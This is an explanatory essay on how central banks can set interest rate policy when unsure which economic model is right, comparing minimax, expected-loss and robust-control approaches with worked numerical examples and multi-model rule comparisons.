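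Suppose energy prices are equally likely to rise or fall next quarter, whichever of two models, D and E, is right. The bank puts the probability of D between 0.3 and 0.7 and judges each policy by its largest expected loss over that range. A steady policy loses 6 in every case. A second policy loses 10 if prices rise and D is right, or if prices fall and E is right, and otherwise loses nothing. If the bank knew that prices would rise, the second policy's largest expected loss would be 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the bank would choose the steady policy. It would make the same choice if it knew that prices would fall, because the probability of E can also be as high as 0.7. But before the bank knows which way prices will move, the second policy's expected loss is 5 whatever the probability of D, so the bank chooses the second policy.

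Once prices have moved, the bank will want to switch to the steady policy and would accept an extra loss of up to 1 to do so. If switching adds 0.9 to its loss, the bank is certain to lose 6.9, when it could have lost only 6 by choosing that policy from the start. Decision theorists call a set of trades that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and Sims objects that minimax leaves a policymaker open to one.

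Barlevy collects several replies. Menahem Yaari has shown that people who minimise expected loss are also open to certain Dutch books. Marciano Siniscalchi denies that any canon of rationality requires everyone to be troubled by such results. Sims expected most policymakers to change their behaviour once they saw the consequences, but Ellsberg's urn examples suggest that many people would not. If a person found Savage's axioms less sensible than their own tastes, Savage himself conceded, "I don't see how I could really controvert him".

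A more practical reply is that the bank can anticipate its own change of mind. Lim and Park propose criteria for a decision-maker who foresees what they will want to do after seeing the data and plans accordingly. In the example, such a bank would adopt the steady policy at once and could not be exploited, but it would have to give up the second policy, which looked better at the outset. For a central bank, anticipating a change of mind matters more than the Dutch book itself, which requires somebody to offer the trades. A bank that reconsiders its rate every few weeks has good reason to avoid a plan it already knows it will want to abandon.

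Sims also thought that defenders of minimax had confused describing behaviour with giving advice. Minimax might explain how consumers behave when they take shortcuts, for example when buying a washing machine. But a central bank has the staff and time to do better, and Sims thought it should meet a higher standard.

### Unlikely models and missing ones

Svensson (2000), in *Robust Control Made Simple*, objected that very unlikely models can determine a minimax policy. In his example, a central bank cares only about inflation and knows only the ranges within which inflation persistence and the slope of the Phillips curve lie. The minimax policy depends only on the ends of those ranges, which are often the least plausible values. For each point of inflation above target, it opens a negative output gap equal to the sum of the two ends of the persistence range divided by the sum of the two ends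 of the slope range. With persistence fixed at 1 and a slope between 0.08 and 0.60, as in the euro-area estimates, the gap is 2 / 0.68, or about 2.9 points. If the bank raises the top of the slope range to 0.80, the gap shrinks to about 2.3 points, even if the bank considers such a slope barely possible.

Savage discussed a statistical problem of the same kind. Someone who wants to estimate a proportion from 100,000 observations would normally use the sample proportion. The minimax estimate is slightly closer to one half. Its advantage is greatest when the true proportion is exactly one half, and even there the usual estimate's expected squared error is only 0.64 per cent larger. If the true proportion is more than about 0.04 from one half, the usual estimate is better. Few people would choose the minimax estimate unless they already had reason to believe the true proportion was very close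 to one half.

Barlevy replies to Svensson that a bank turns to minimax because it has no probabilities, and without them it cannot call the worst case unlikely. This is correct for a bank that knows nothing about the probabilities, but few banks know so little. In the three-policy example, the bank only needs to be confident that C has a probability below one third to know that the cautious policy is not the best under any probabilities it takes seriously. Barlevy's better point is that a policy designed for the worst case often does well in similar cases too.

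Sims was more concerned about what the models left out. In 2001 economists were applying minimax to errors in the coefficients of small linear models, and Sims thought these errors relatively unimportant. Nobody knew whether steady inflation raises or lowers output in the long run, or how easily an economy could fall into a deflationary spiral once the policy rate reached the effective lower bound, the level below which a central bank cannot usefully cut it. The three monetary papers Sims examined ignored this bound and treated output above its normal level as just as bad as output below it. They also described the economy in terms of deviations from a normal state, so doubt could change how strongly the bank responded to events but not the average inflation rate it should aim for. Sims feared that talk of robustness would draw attention away from errors that were harder to model and more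 controversial.

This is a serious criticism of those papers, but it is not a reason to prefer expected loss to minimax, because a bank that averages over the same small linear models will also overlook the lower bound. The remedy is a better list of models, to which a bank can apply either rule.

### Minimax as a check on beliefs

Sims rejected minimax as a decision rule but thought it could help policymakers examine their beliefs. Policymakers who follow reasonable-looking procedures may not realise what beliefs those procedures imply, and might reject the beliefs if they saw them written down. Sims suggested computing the minimax policy, working out which probabilities would justify it, and asking whether they are believable. The bank should discard the policy if the probabilities are absurd, but if they seem reasonable on reflection, the bank may have found a danger that its usual procedures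 underrate.

In the three-policy example, the committee would have to ask whether it can believe that C has a probability of 0.425. If staff had put the probability at 0.1 because C has never happened, some members might think that too low, though probably not by that much. They might settle on 0.3, which would make the middle policy best. Economists have done this calculation for minimax rules in euro-area models.

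Lim and Park propose a similar check for decisions that depend on data. They take the least favourable prior, update it with the data, and ask whether a reasonable person would act on the result. They warn that this prior isn't anyone's actual belief, because it depends on the criterion and on the options available. In the example, the minimax bank's prior gives C a probability of 1, which no data can change, so it would fail the test.

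### How much the bank is willing to say

Everyone in this debate accepts that a bank should drop a policy if another is at least as good in every model and better in some. This seldom leaves only one policy, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls situations with a single best rule "rare and uninteresting". Barlevy argues that, without probabilities, no criterion for choosing among the remaining policies is uniquely correct. He quotes Charles Manski's view that "the appeal of the maximin rule is a personal rather than normative matter". Maximin is minimax stated in terms of gains. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms show only that choosing by maximin is consistent, not that it is uniquely correct.

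Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that policymakers can choose sensibly without first deciding which theory to accept. Savage and Sims would reply that the choice usually implies probabilities anyway, so it is better to state and debate them.

A bank can also take a position between these two. It can say that the probability of C is at most some figure, leave everything else open, and pick the policy whose largest expected loss is smallest:

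| Highest probability allowed for C | Cautious | Middle | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 4.4 | **3.9** |
| 0.3 | 5.3 | **5.2** | 5.7 |
| 0.4 | **5.4** | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 1 | **6** | 8 | 12 |

The last row is ordinary minimax. Most of the disagreement is about which row a central bank can honestly choose. Sims would have the bank go further and assign a single probability to each model, while a strict user of minimax refuses to rule out any probability for a model on the list. But that user has in effect assigned a probability of zero to every model left off the list.

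## Computing the policy: when doubt calls for less action and when for more

After choosing its models and criterion, a bank must still work out whether its doubts should make it move its rate more or less than a confident bank would. Problems small enough to solve by hand show what the answer depends on. In each, a shock would push inflation x points above target if the bank did nothing, and the bank chooses a response r to offset it. The response is scaled so that r = 1 lowers inflation by one point in the reference model. The miss is then x − r and the loss is its square, so a bank without doubts sets r = x and hits its target.

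### Doubt about the effect of policy

In 1967 William Brainard considered a policymaker who does not know how strongly policy works. Suppose the effect of one unit of response has mean k and variance s². The expected loss is

(x − kr)² + s²r² + a constant for other shocks

The first term is the square of the average miss, and the bank could reduce it to zero by setting r = x/k. The second is the variance that the bank adds by acting, which grows with the size of the response. The best compromise is

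r = kx / (k² + s²)

With k = 1 and s² = 0.25, this gives r = 0.8x. A full response hits the target on average, and its expected loss, leaving out the constant, is 0.25x². The smaller response misses by 0.2x on average, but its expected loss is lower, at 0.04x² + 0.16x² = 0.20x².

This is the classic case for attenuation, which means responding less to news because of uncertainty. It also suited central bankers' temperament. Tetlow (2018), in *The Monetary Policy Response to Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, quotes Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, who kept Brainard's result in mind while in office and thought "a little stodginess at the central bank is entirely appropriate".

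Brainard did not present attenuation as a general rule, and his formula shows why. The constant doesn't depend on r, so doubt about other shocks leaves the response at 0.8x, however large those shocks are. Doubt about the size of x doesn't change the response either, as long as the bank responds to its best estimate of x. Walsh (2004), in *Implications of a Changing Economic Structure for the Strategy of Monetary Policy*, points out that noisy data justify a weaker reaction to the published figure, but not to the estimate the bank derives from it. If half the variance in the measured output gap is noise, a reading of −2 implies a best estimate of about −1, and the bank should respond to −1 in full.

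The formula also assumes that the strength of policy is unrelated to the other shocks. If policy tends to be strongest when those shocks push inflation up, acting makes inflation less variable, and the bank should do more. For a one-point shock, a covariance of 0.25 between policy strength and the other shocks would raise the response from 0.8 back to 1. Tetlow says that such covariances make it hard to generalise, although attenuation is the usual result in the applications he knows.

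### When the bank knows only a range

Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, solves the same problem for a bank that uses minimax and knows only that the effect of policy lies between a low value L and a high value H. If L is positive, the largest miss must occur at one end of the range. If policy turns out weak, the bank does too little and inflation stays x − Lr above target. If policy turns out strong, the bank does too much and inflation falls Hr − x below target. A larger response shrinks the first miss and enlarges the second, so the bank does best when they are equal:

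r = 2x / (L + H)

If L is zero or negative, the minimax response is zero.

| Range for the effect of policy | Response | Largest miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.00x | 0.50x |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.80x | 0.60x |
| 0.4 to 1.2 | 1.25x | 0.50x |
| 0.01 to 2 | 0.995x | 0.99x |
| −0.01 to 2 | 0 | 1.00x |

A bank whose best estimate is 1 will therefore respond less if its range extends further above 1 than below it, and more if the range extends further below. For example, a range from half the estimate to twice the estimate has a midpoint of 1.25, so the bank responds less. If the range is symmetric, doubt has no effect on the response. Barlevy expects banks to face symmetric ranges often, because an estimate from past data with symmetric errors is equally likely to be too high or too low.

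If every effect between 0.5 and 1.5 is equally likely, the response with the lowest expected loss is 0.92x, while the minimax response is x. Barlevy describes minimax as producing a more extreme form of Brainard's attenuation, which is true only when the range includes zero.

In that case the bank does nothing, because no response is sure to help. The imaginary opponent can always choose an effect of zero, or one with the wrong sign. Moving the low end of the range from 0.01 to −0.01 abruptly cuts the response from almost x to zero. With the low end at −0.01, a response of 0.995x has a largest loss of 1.02x², against x² for doing nothing. By doing nothing, the bank reduces its worst-case loss by 0.02x² but gives up nearly all the benefit of policy in the ordinary case. If the true effect is 1, a response of 0.995x misses the target by 0.005x, while inaction misses it by x. A bank that treated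 all the effects in the range as equally likely would respond by about 0.75x with either range.

Barlevy sees a "tail-wagging-the-dog aspect" in this, which is the strongest form of Svensson's complaint about unlikely models. No statistical test on a realistic amount of data could distinguish an effect of 0.01 from one of −0.01, yet the bank's policy depends entirely on whether it treats −0.01 as possible.

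### Doubt about persistence

Suppose now that the bank knows the effect of policy but not how long shocks last. Each period's shock is ρ times the previous one plus a new part that nobody can forecast. The bank sees the previous shock but must respond before it sees the current one. It follows a fixed rule, responding by *a* times the previous shock. If it knew ρ, it would set *a* = ρ and miss its target only by the new part.

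If the bank knows only that ρ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the midpoint of 0.7 may look like a natural choice. It is wrong by 0.2 at either end, but the two errors don't cost the same, because persistent shocks accumulate and so become larger. Measured in units of the variance of the new part, the avoidable loss per period is

(ρ − a)² / (1 − ρ²)

With a = 0.7, this is 0.21 if ρ is 0.9 and only 0.05 if ρ is 0.5. The minimax rule sets a = 0.77, which makes the two values equal at about 0.09. The bank therefore responds as if shocks were more persistent than the midpoint of its range implies.

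A bank that minimises expected loss also responds more strongly. If it thinks all values between 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely, it sets a at about 0.74. If it thinks only 0.5 and 0.9 are possible, and equally likely, it sets a at 0.82, which is more aggressive than minimax. So the stronger response comes from the way persistent shocks accumulate and does not depend on fear of the worst case.

The result depends on judging a fixed rule by its performance over many periods. A bank that knew the previous shock and looked only one period ahead would consider errors of equal size equally harmful and would choose 0.7. Barlevy, following a 1999 comment by Thomas Sargent, also assumes that the bank cannot learn ρ over time and adjust.

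In this problem the bank can't influence later shocks. In most models inflation has some momentum, so some of the inflation the bank fails to remove today carries over to tomorrow. Doubt about this momentum can justify stronger action, an idea that *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces to a 1979 paper by Roger Craine. The 2023 paper also lists several confirmations in more complex models. One of them, Söderström's *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002), explains that a strong response now leaves the bank less uncertain about future inflation.

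Suppose, for example, that one point of excess inflation remains this year. If persistence is certain to be 0.7, next year's squared miss will be 0.49. If persistence is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1, the average is still 0.7, but the expected squared miss is (0.16 + 1) / 2 = 0.58. Doubt here raises the expected loss from leaving inflation alone, rather than from acting as in Brainard's problem. Söderström found that doubt about the other parameters in his model weakened the response.

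Tetlow gives a fuller example, using a small model of the economy in which inflation persistence is equally likely to take any value from 0.76 to 1. A bank that ignored its doubts would set policy for the average, 0.88, and raise its interest rate by 1.59 points for each point of inflation and 1.67 for each point of the output gap. If persistence turned out to be 0.76, this rule would do about as well as one designed for 0.76. If it were 1, so that a temporary shock changed inflation permanently, the loss would be much larger, and a rule designed for 1 would have avoided a substantial part of it. The bank minimises its expected loss by acting as if persistence were about 0.94. Under minimax, it acts as if persistence were 1.

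Minimax goes to the end of the range here because high persistence does damage even when the bank knows about it. In Barlevy's problem, the unavoidable loss when ρ is known is the same for every ρ, so the minimax bank balances the two ends, whereas Tetlow's has no reason to. The drawback is that Tetlow's bank behaves as if it were certain of a value that it considers no more likely than 0.76. Tetlow's more modest conclusion, that caution differs from gradualism and sometimes calls for a more aggressive response, holds under either criterion.

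Walsh tested the same idea in a model where people look ahead when they set prices. He took an interest rate rule designed for inflation shocks with a persistence of 0.35 and varied the true persistence. Keeping this rule instead of redesigning it raised the loss by less than 20 per cent when true persistence was below 0.7, but by much more when shocks were very persistent. The largest increase was smaller for a rule designed for a persistence of 0.70. Walsh therefore suggests that policymakers act as if inflation were more persistent than they believe.

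This advice doesn't always mean larger coefficients. When Walsh raised the assumed momentum of inflation, the best Taylor rule responded less to inflation and the output gap. The coefficients rose in a rule that adjusts the previous period's rate in response to inflation and the change in the output gap. For the euro area, Brandao-Marques and colleagues find that uncertainty about wages, profits and prices calls for raising rates earlier. The European Central Bank made a similar argument when it appealed to robust control in 2022.

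### Hansen and Sargent's penalty game

A range has a hard edge: the bank takes one value fully into account and ignores the next. Hansen and Sargent avoid this by letting the imaginary opponent choose any distortion, at a price. In a one-period version, the opponent adds w to the bank's miss and pays a penalty of θw². The bank also dislikes moving its rate and pays 0.5r² for doing so. The bank chooses r to make the following sum small, and the opponent chooses w to make it large:

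(x − r + w)² + 0.5r² − θw²

The penalty is proportional to the relative entropy of the distortion, w²/2.

For a given response, the most harmful distortion is w = (x − r) / (θ − 1). The number θ has to be greater than 1, since otherwise the opponent could do unlimited harm. Putting this distortion back into the sum leaves the bank to minimise

[θ / (θ − 1)] × (x − r)² + 0.5r²

| θ | Weight on the squared miss | Response |
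|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no doubt) | 1 | 0.67x |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.71x |
| 2 | 2 | 0.80x |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.86x |

Doubt acts like a heavier penalty on missing the target. The penalty on moving the rate stays the same, so the bank moves the rate more. The opponent's distortion is proportional to the miss that the bank leaves, so the bank protects itself by leaving a smaller miss. If there were no penalty on moving the rate, the bank would set r = x at any value of θ, and doubt would have no effect on the rate.

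With θ = 2, the opponent's distortion is 0.2x. If the reference model is right, the robust response has a loss of 0.36x², compared with 0.33x² for the response without doubt. If inflation turns out 0.2x higher, the losses are 0.48x² and 0.51x² respectively. In this example, the robust response adds as much loss when the model is right as it avoids when the model is wrong by the feared amount.

Giordani and Söderlind (2004), in *Solution of macromodels with Hansen–Sargent robust policies*, explain that the opponent hides its distortions behind the economy's ordinary shocks. A noisier economy can hide larger distortions, so the bank guards against larger ones. Halving the variance of the shock lowers the response at θ = 2 from 0.80x to 0.73x, and with no noise the response returns to 0.67x. In Brainard's problem, by contrast, noise of this kind has no effect on policy.

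When the game runs over many periods in Walsh's forward-looking model, the worst case has larger and more persistent inflation shocks than the reference model. The robust bank therefore raises its rate further, and output at first falls more sharply. If the reference model was right, output recovers quickly.

The same policy is right for a bank that trusts its model completely but is unusually averse to bad outcomes. An outsider who saw only the interest rate could not tell the two banks apart. Walsh points out that the doubting bank's worst-case model depends on how much the committee cares about inflation and output, so the staff can't prepare forecasts from it without first knowing these preferences. The doubting bank would also have to explain its decisions with forecasts it doesn't believe.

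### Doubt about the trade-off between targets

With two targets, "aggressive" can be an ambiguous word. Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, looked for minimax Taylor rules in a forward-looking model with uncertain parameters. Barlevy reduces the problem to a single equation:

inflation = λ × output gap + x

Here x is a shock to costs, inflation is measured from its target, and the loss is a weighted sum of squared inflation and the squared output gap. With equal weights, a bank that knows λ responds to the shock by setting the output gap to −λx / (1 + λ²). With the euro-area slope of λ = 0.34 and a one-point shock, the bank sets an output gap of −0.30 and accepts inflation 0.90 points above target.

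If λ could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.60, the worst case is 0.08, because lowering inflation then requires the largest loss of output. The minimax bank therefore opens an output gap of only −0.08 and accepts inflation 0.99 points above target. Barlevy accurately calls this a more aggressive stabilisation of output, but someone who cared about inflation would call it timid.

Doubt about the slope has the opposite effect when the shock is to demand. A demand shock moves the output gap directly, and a steeper slope passes more of that movement into inflation. The worst case for the bank is therefore the steepest slope in the range. Walsh shows something similar for a bank that minimises expected loss. Doubt about the slope weakens that bank's response to cost shocks and, if it dislikes moving its rate, strengthens its response to demand shocks.

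This may explain why two versions of Giannoni's model seem to disagree. In Barlevy's simplified version, which has no demand shocks, the bank acts as if λ had its lowest value. Walsh reports that in the full model, which includes them, the bank acts as if λ had its highest value unless demand disturbances are very persistent. In a later paper, *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, Giannoni adds doubt about the shocks themselves and finds that the robust rule is likely to respond more strongly to both inflation and the output gap.

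### Why early studies found aggressive policies

Several of the first researchers to apply robust control to monetary policy, including Sargent, Giannoni, and Onatski and Stock, recommended stronger responses than a bank confident in its model would choose. Some readers concluded that robust control inherently leads to aggressive policy. Barlevy suggests that this helps explain why policymakers who had learned caution from Brainard were cool toward the method.

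But these studies reached their results for different reasons. Sargent allowed for errors that persist, and underestimating such errors does a lot of damage. In Giannoni's model, the bank was unsure of the trade-off between its targets. Onatski and Stock found more aggressive policies under most, but not all, descriptions of the bank's doubt, and Onatski and Williams attributed much of the aggression to errors that change very slowly.

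Dennis (2006), in *Robust Control with Commitment*, reached a different result with Hansen and Sargent's game. He studied two forward-looking models in which the bank can make binding promises about future policy. As in the studies that found aggressive policies, the bank mainly feared that shocks would be more persistent than its model allowed, but the robust policy was attenuated. When he also let the bank fear errors in the public's expectations, the robust policy in the simpler model was identical to the policy without doubt, because the right promises could shield the economy from model errors entirely.

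Giordani and Söderlind had used that simpler model and found that robustness made policy more aggressive. They concentrated on a bank that cannot make binding promises, which accounts for some of the difference. Some may also come from an error in the method. To judge a robust policy, one must calculate how the economy behaves under it when the reference model is correct. Dennis showed that Hansen and Sargent's original method for this was generally invalid for a bank that makes promises, because it failed to carry the bank's fears over into those promises. Hansen and Sargent revised the problem in their book after he told them.

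Barlevy concludes that whether doubt calls for more or less action depends on asymmetries in the problem, not on the criterion. A bank should do less if acting exposes it to more risk, or if policy is more likely to be far too strong than far too weak. It should do more if underestimating a danger does more harm than overestimating it. The examples support him on the direction, but the criterion can determine whether a given asymmetry matters, as it did for the symmetric range of 0.5 to 1.5. The criterion also affects how much the bank adjusts. In Tetlow's model, minimizing expected loss led to 0.94 and minimax to 1.

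The adjustment may be small in practice. Walsh cites work by Glenn Rudebusch in which allowing for uncertain parameters barely changed the coefficients of the best simple rule for the American economy. Different doubts can also offset one another. The bank that thinks every persistence from 0.5 to 0.9 equally likely responds by 0.74 times the previous shock. If it is also unsure of the effect of policy, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, it minimises its expected loss by responding by only 0.60 times the previous shock, less than the 0.7 it would choose with neither doubt.

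## Testing one rule in several models

The procedure closest to what central bank staff do uses a few existing models and requires no worst-case calculation. Economists find the best interest rate rule for each model, test it in all the others, and look for a rule that performs tolerably in every model. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, has published a rule built this way.

The rules are nearly always simple ones like Taylor's, which set the policy rate from a handful of figures. A common form is

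policy rate = s × last quarter's policy rate + a × inflation + b × output gap

with the policy rate and inflation measured from their normal levels. Taylor's rule has s = 0, a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. A bank with s = 0.8 and a = 0.3 raises its rate by only 0.3 points in the first quarter after inflation goes up by a point. If inflation stays there, the rate ends up 0.3 / (1 − 0.8) = 1.5 points higher, as under Taylor's rule. Economists call this smoothing. With s = 1, the rate keeps rising for as long as inflation is above target, and with s above 1 each increase leads to a larger one unless inflation or output falls.

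Simplicity matters when a rule has to work in several models. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty*, compared four models and found that extra variables and lags barely improved a rule's performance in the model it was designed for. In the other models, the complicated rules typically did poorly.

### Rules that respond to forecasts

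Since policy acts with a lag, it seems sensible for a rule to respond to forecast inflation instead of current inflation. Levin, Wieland and Williams (2003), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, tested such rules in five models of the American economy. One was a two-equation textbook model, and the others were larger estimated models, including the Federal Reserve staff's. In all five, people have rational expectations, meaning they forecast as well as the model allows.

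They first took ten forecast-based rules from earlier research, half of them by analysts at the central banks of Canada, England and Australia. Only two gave a single predictable outcome in every model. The other eight allowed multiple equilibria in at least one model, so inflation and output could jump merely because people expected them to. This happens most easily when a rule responds to forecasts far ahead. If everyone expects a burst of inflation to be over in two years, a bank that watches only the two-year forecast does little to prevent the burst, and the expectation can come true. One of the eight rules, which approximated the reference rule in the Bank of Canada's projection model, responded to inflation two years ahead and allowed multiple equilibria in four of the five models.

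Levin and colleagues found the best rule in each model and tested it in the others. When the bank gave output a third as much weight as inflation, they found that in the textbook model, the best rule from the most sluggish model produced a loss 831 per cent above that of a good simple rule. In the sluggish model, the textbook model's best rule produced a loss 174 per cent above that of a good simple rule. The best rule from Taylor's multicountry model did much better, with excess losses of at most 22 per cent in the other models. But when the bank weighted output and inflation equally, the best rule from Taylor's model allowed multiple equilibria in the textbook model.

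The rule they finally recommended starts from last quarter's policy rate and adds 0.4 points for each point by which inflation is forecast to exceed its target a year ahead, and 0.4 for each point of output gap. For a bank that gave output either of those weights in its loss, the rule's loss was within 20 per cent of a good simple rule's in all five models. For a bank that cared only about inflation, it was as much as 379 per cent higher in one model. Using forecasts helped little, never cutting the loss by more than a fifth, and the best forecast horizon was never more than a year.

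### Models that disagree about expectations

*Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models* (Levin and Williams, 2003) uses three models of the American economy that differ more deeply. In the first, spending and prices depend on what people expect, and inflation does not depend on its own past. The second is the Rudebusch–Svensson model that Onatski and Stock used, in which inflation depends on its own past and expected future policy has no effect. The third, by Jeffrey Fuhrer, lies between these two. People look ahead, but their habits and contracts make spending and inflation slow to change.

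The table shows the percentage by which each rule's loss exceeds the lowest achievable in that model. The bank here gives equal weight to inflation and output, and half as much to changes in its interest rate. For scale, the American economy's actual loss on this measure was about 125 per cent higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s. Levin and Williams therefore regard an excess of 25 or even 50 per cent as satisfactory, and one well above 100 per cent as unacceptable.

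| Rule | Smoothing (s) | Forward-looking model | Fuhrer's model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the forward-looking model | 1.5 | 4 | 48 | unstable |
| Best in Fuhrer's model | 0.9 | 24 | 10 | 581 |
| Best in the backward-looking model | 0.1 | 50 | 32 | 1 |
| Lowest expected loss, equal probabilities | 0.6 | 26 | 15 | 12 |
| Minimax | 0.9 | 27 | 10 | 89 |

Heavy smoothing works well when people look ahead. After a small rise in the policy rate, they expect more to follow and cut their spending at once. In the backward-looking model nobody looks ahead, so the rate goes on rising long after it should have stopped, and the swings in the economy keep growing.

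A compromise is possible because the forward-looking model's loss rises only slowly as the rule moves away from the best one for that model. Levin and Williams call such a model "fault-tolerant", a term borrowed from engineering. The backward-looking model performs badly if smoothing goes much above about 0.75, while the other two do reasonably well with less than their ideal amount, so a rule with moderate smoothing is acceptable in all three. Levin and Williams then tested the equal-probability rule in five models they had not used to choose it, and its excess losses ranged from 5 to 52 per cent.

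If the bank cares only about inflation and steady interest rates, no compromise works that well. The best one had an average loss about 60 to 75 per cent above the ideal. In the two models where people look ahead, the bank can control inflation largely through expectations, and responding to the output gap only makes inflation less stable. In the backward-looking model, policy reaches inflation only through output, so the bank must respond strongly to the gap.

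The minimax rule does badly here for a reason unrelated to robustness. Fuhrer's economy is hard to stabilise, with a loss of 19.5 even under ideal policy, against 11.3 in the backward-looking model. Switching from the equal-probability rule to minimax lowers the bank's worst loss from 22.5 to 21.5 but raises its loss in the backward-looking model from 12.7 to 21.5. Under minimax regret, the bank would prefer the equal-probability rule, whose largest regret is 3.0, compared with 10.2 for minimax.

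Small changes in the minimax rule's coefficients can also raise losses sharply, and no committee follows a rule to the second decimal place. The minimax rule's three coefficients match those of the best rule for Fuhrer's model to one decimal place, but in the backward-looking model its excess loss is 89 per cent and the other rule's is 581 per cent.

### The euro area: what insurance costs

In 1999, the European Central Bank (ECB) began setting interest rates for a currency area that had not existed before. Its staff estimated their first models on data combined from the member countries, which had until then run separate monetary policies. In *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, Kuester and Wieland (2008) used four models developed at the ECB to examine how much performance policymakers would sacrifice by guarding against the worst of them.

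The Area-Wide model, which the bank used in its forecasts, is largely backward-looking. The Smets–Wouters model is the most forward-looking and derives behaviour from the plans of households and firms. Two smaller models by Günter Coenen and Volker Wieland differ only in how wage contracts work, which makes inflation more persistent in one than in the other. Kuester and Wieland simulated an unexpected rise in the policy rate in each model, with the bank following the same estimated rule afterwards. Inflation took more than five years to reach its low point in the Area-Wide model, while the effect faded soonest in the Smets–Wouters model.

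They argue that percentages exaggerate the disagreement when a model's loss is small to begin with, so they convert each excess loss into an equivalent rise in the standard deviation of inflation. The table gives this premium, in percentage points, for a bank that puts no weight on output, the case closest to the ECB, whose treaty puts price stability first.

| Rule | Coenen–Wieland, more persistent | Coenen–Wieland, less persistent | Smets–Wouters | Area-Wide |
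|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in Smets–Wouters | 2.06 | 0.04 | 0 | unstable |
| Lowest expected loss, equal probabilities | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Halfway between expected loss and minimax | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Minimax | 0 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The equal-probability rule's loss in the Smets–Wouters model is 53 per cent above the best simple rule's, but the premium is only 0.16 points. Kuester and Wieland conclude that even a bank concerned only with inflation can protect itself with little added loss. This holds for their four models, but the same conversion applied to Levin and Williams's figures gives premiums of about 0.4 to 0.7 points, so the compromise still appears to add considerable loss in the American models. Part of the gap arises because Levin and Williams used quarterly inflation, which is more volatile than the annual rate.

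Minimax lowered the worst-case loss by 7 per cent compared with the equal-probability rule. It raised expected loss by 17 per cent for a bank that ignores output, by 9 per cent for one that gives output half the weight of inflation, and by 6 per cent for one that weights them equally. In an earlier version of the paper, Kuester and Wieland (2005) summarised this as a rise of roughly 1 per cent in expected loss for each 1 per cent cut in the worst-case loss. That ratio is about right for a bank that weights the two equally, but for a bank with the ECB's priorities the rise in expected loss is more than twice as large.

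Following Sims, they also worked out which beliefs would justify the minimax rule. If the bank ignores output, it would have to be certain that the more persistent Coenen–Wieland model is true. If it weights output and inflation equally, it would have to give that model a probability of 96 per cent and the Area-Wide model 4 per cent. Few people at the ECB are likely to have believed anything like this. The minimax rule is the best rule, or nearly the best, for the economy that is hardest to stabilise, and it is hard to call it insurance when the premium in the Area-Wide model rises from 0.12 to 0.57.

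Kuester and Wieland also objected that slightly more smoothing than the minimax rule prescribes sharply worsens results in the Area-Wide model, whereas the equal-probability rule leaves some margin for error. Their other objection, which Savage had also made, was that the minimax rule is unaffected by evidence. They gave the four models equal probabilities in 1999 and updated them with each quarter's data. By the end of 2005, the less persistent Coenen–Wieland model had a probability of about 70 per cent and the other three about 10 per cent each, but the minimax rule had not changed.

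They propose minimising a mixture of expected loss and worst-case loss. With half the weight on each and equal starting probabilities, the bank acts as if the model with the largest loss had a probability of 62.5 per cent and the others 12.5 per cent each. This reduces the premium in the Area-Wide model from 0.57 to 0.24. The bank still has to choose the mixture, but it can see the resulting premium.

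### Errors that all the models share

A rule that does well in every model may fail in the real economy if the models are wrong in the same way. Thomas Sargent suggested in 1999 that the comforting results of the four-model study by Levin and colleagues might reflect how similar the models were. His suspicion was justified. Rules with s = 1 did well in all four models, which had rational expectations, but they typically make the economy unstable in the Rudebusch–Svensson model, which does not. Adding more models with rational expectations would not have revealed this problem. Levin and colleagues added such models in their five-model study and again recommended a rule with s = 1.

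Even the more varied sets of models leave important assumptions untested. Levin and Williams assume that the central bank observes the output gap without error, although misjudgements of potential output were among the Federal Reserve staff's largest errors. Two of Sims's complaints also apply. Kuester and Wieland's four models all describe movements around a known normal state, and the five-model study omits the effective lower bound. Kuester and Wieland also assume that the public knows the bank's rule and believes the bank will follow it.

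Counting the models in which a rule performs well therefore overstates the evidence for it. If ten models share an assumption that has a one in five chance of being false, testing a rule in all ten doesn't show how it would perform if that assumption were false. Shared assumptions are common because economists read the same journals, estimate their models on the same data and build on one another's equations. One model from a different tradition can provide a better test than several refinements of the usual one, as the Rudebusch–Svensson model did here.

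### Larger comparisons in the 2020s

The Macroeconomic Model Data Base, an archive that runs published models on one computing platform, has made comparing models much easier. In *Robust frequency-based monetary policy rules*, Dück and Verona (2023) used 29 American and nine euro-area models from the archive, whereas earlier American studies of this kind had used at most seven. They looked for rules that steady inflation and growth over cycles of two to eight years, ignoring brief fluctuations. Their rules respond to output growth instead of the output gap, partly because the models differ in how they define potential output.

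They found that a bank with this aim should respond less strongly to inflation than the usual single-model calculation implies, and less strongly still once it allows for doubt about the model. Dück and Verona (2025), in *Beyond one-size-fits-all*, reach the same conclusion and add that ignoring model doubt can make results much worse, while guarding against it worsens them only slightly. This supports Kuester and Wieland on how much a compromise sacrifices. The findings also give cautious central bankers an argument that does not depend on Brainard's formula.

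The larger list gives much less protection against errors that the models share. All 38 are dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, the standard modern type, in which households and firms plan ahead in the face of random shocks. Dück and Verona acknowledge that the models share a methodological core. Only one has a purely backward-looking Phillips curve. None of the American models uses data after 2017, so their estimates reflect neither the pandemic nor the inflation that followed.

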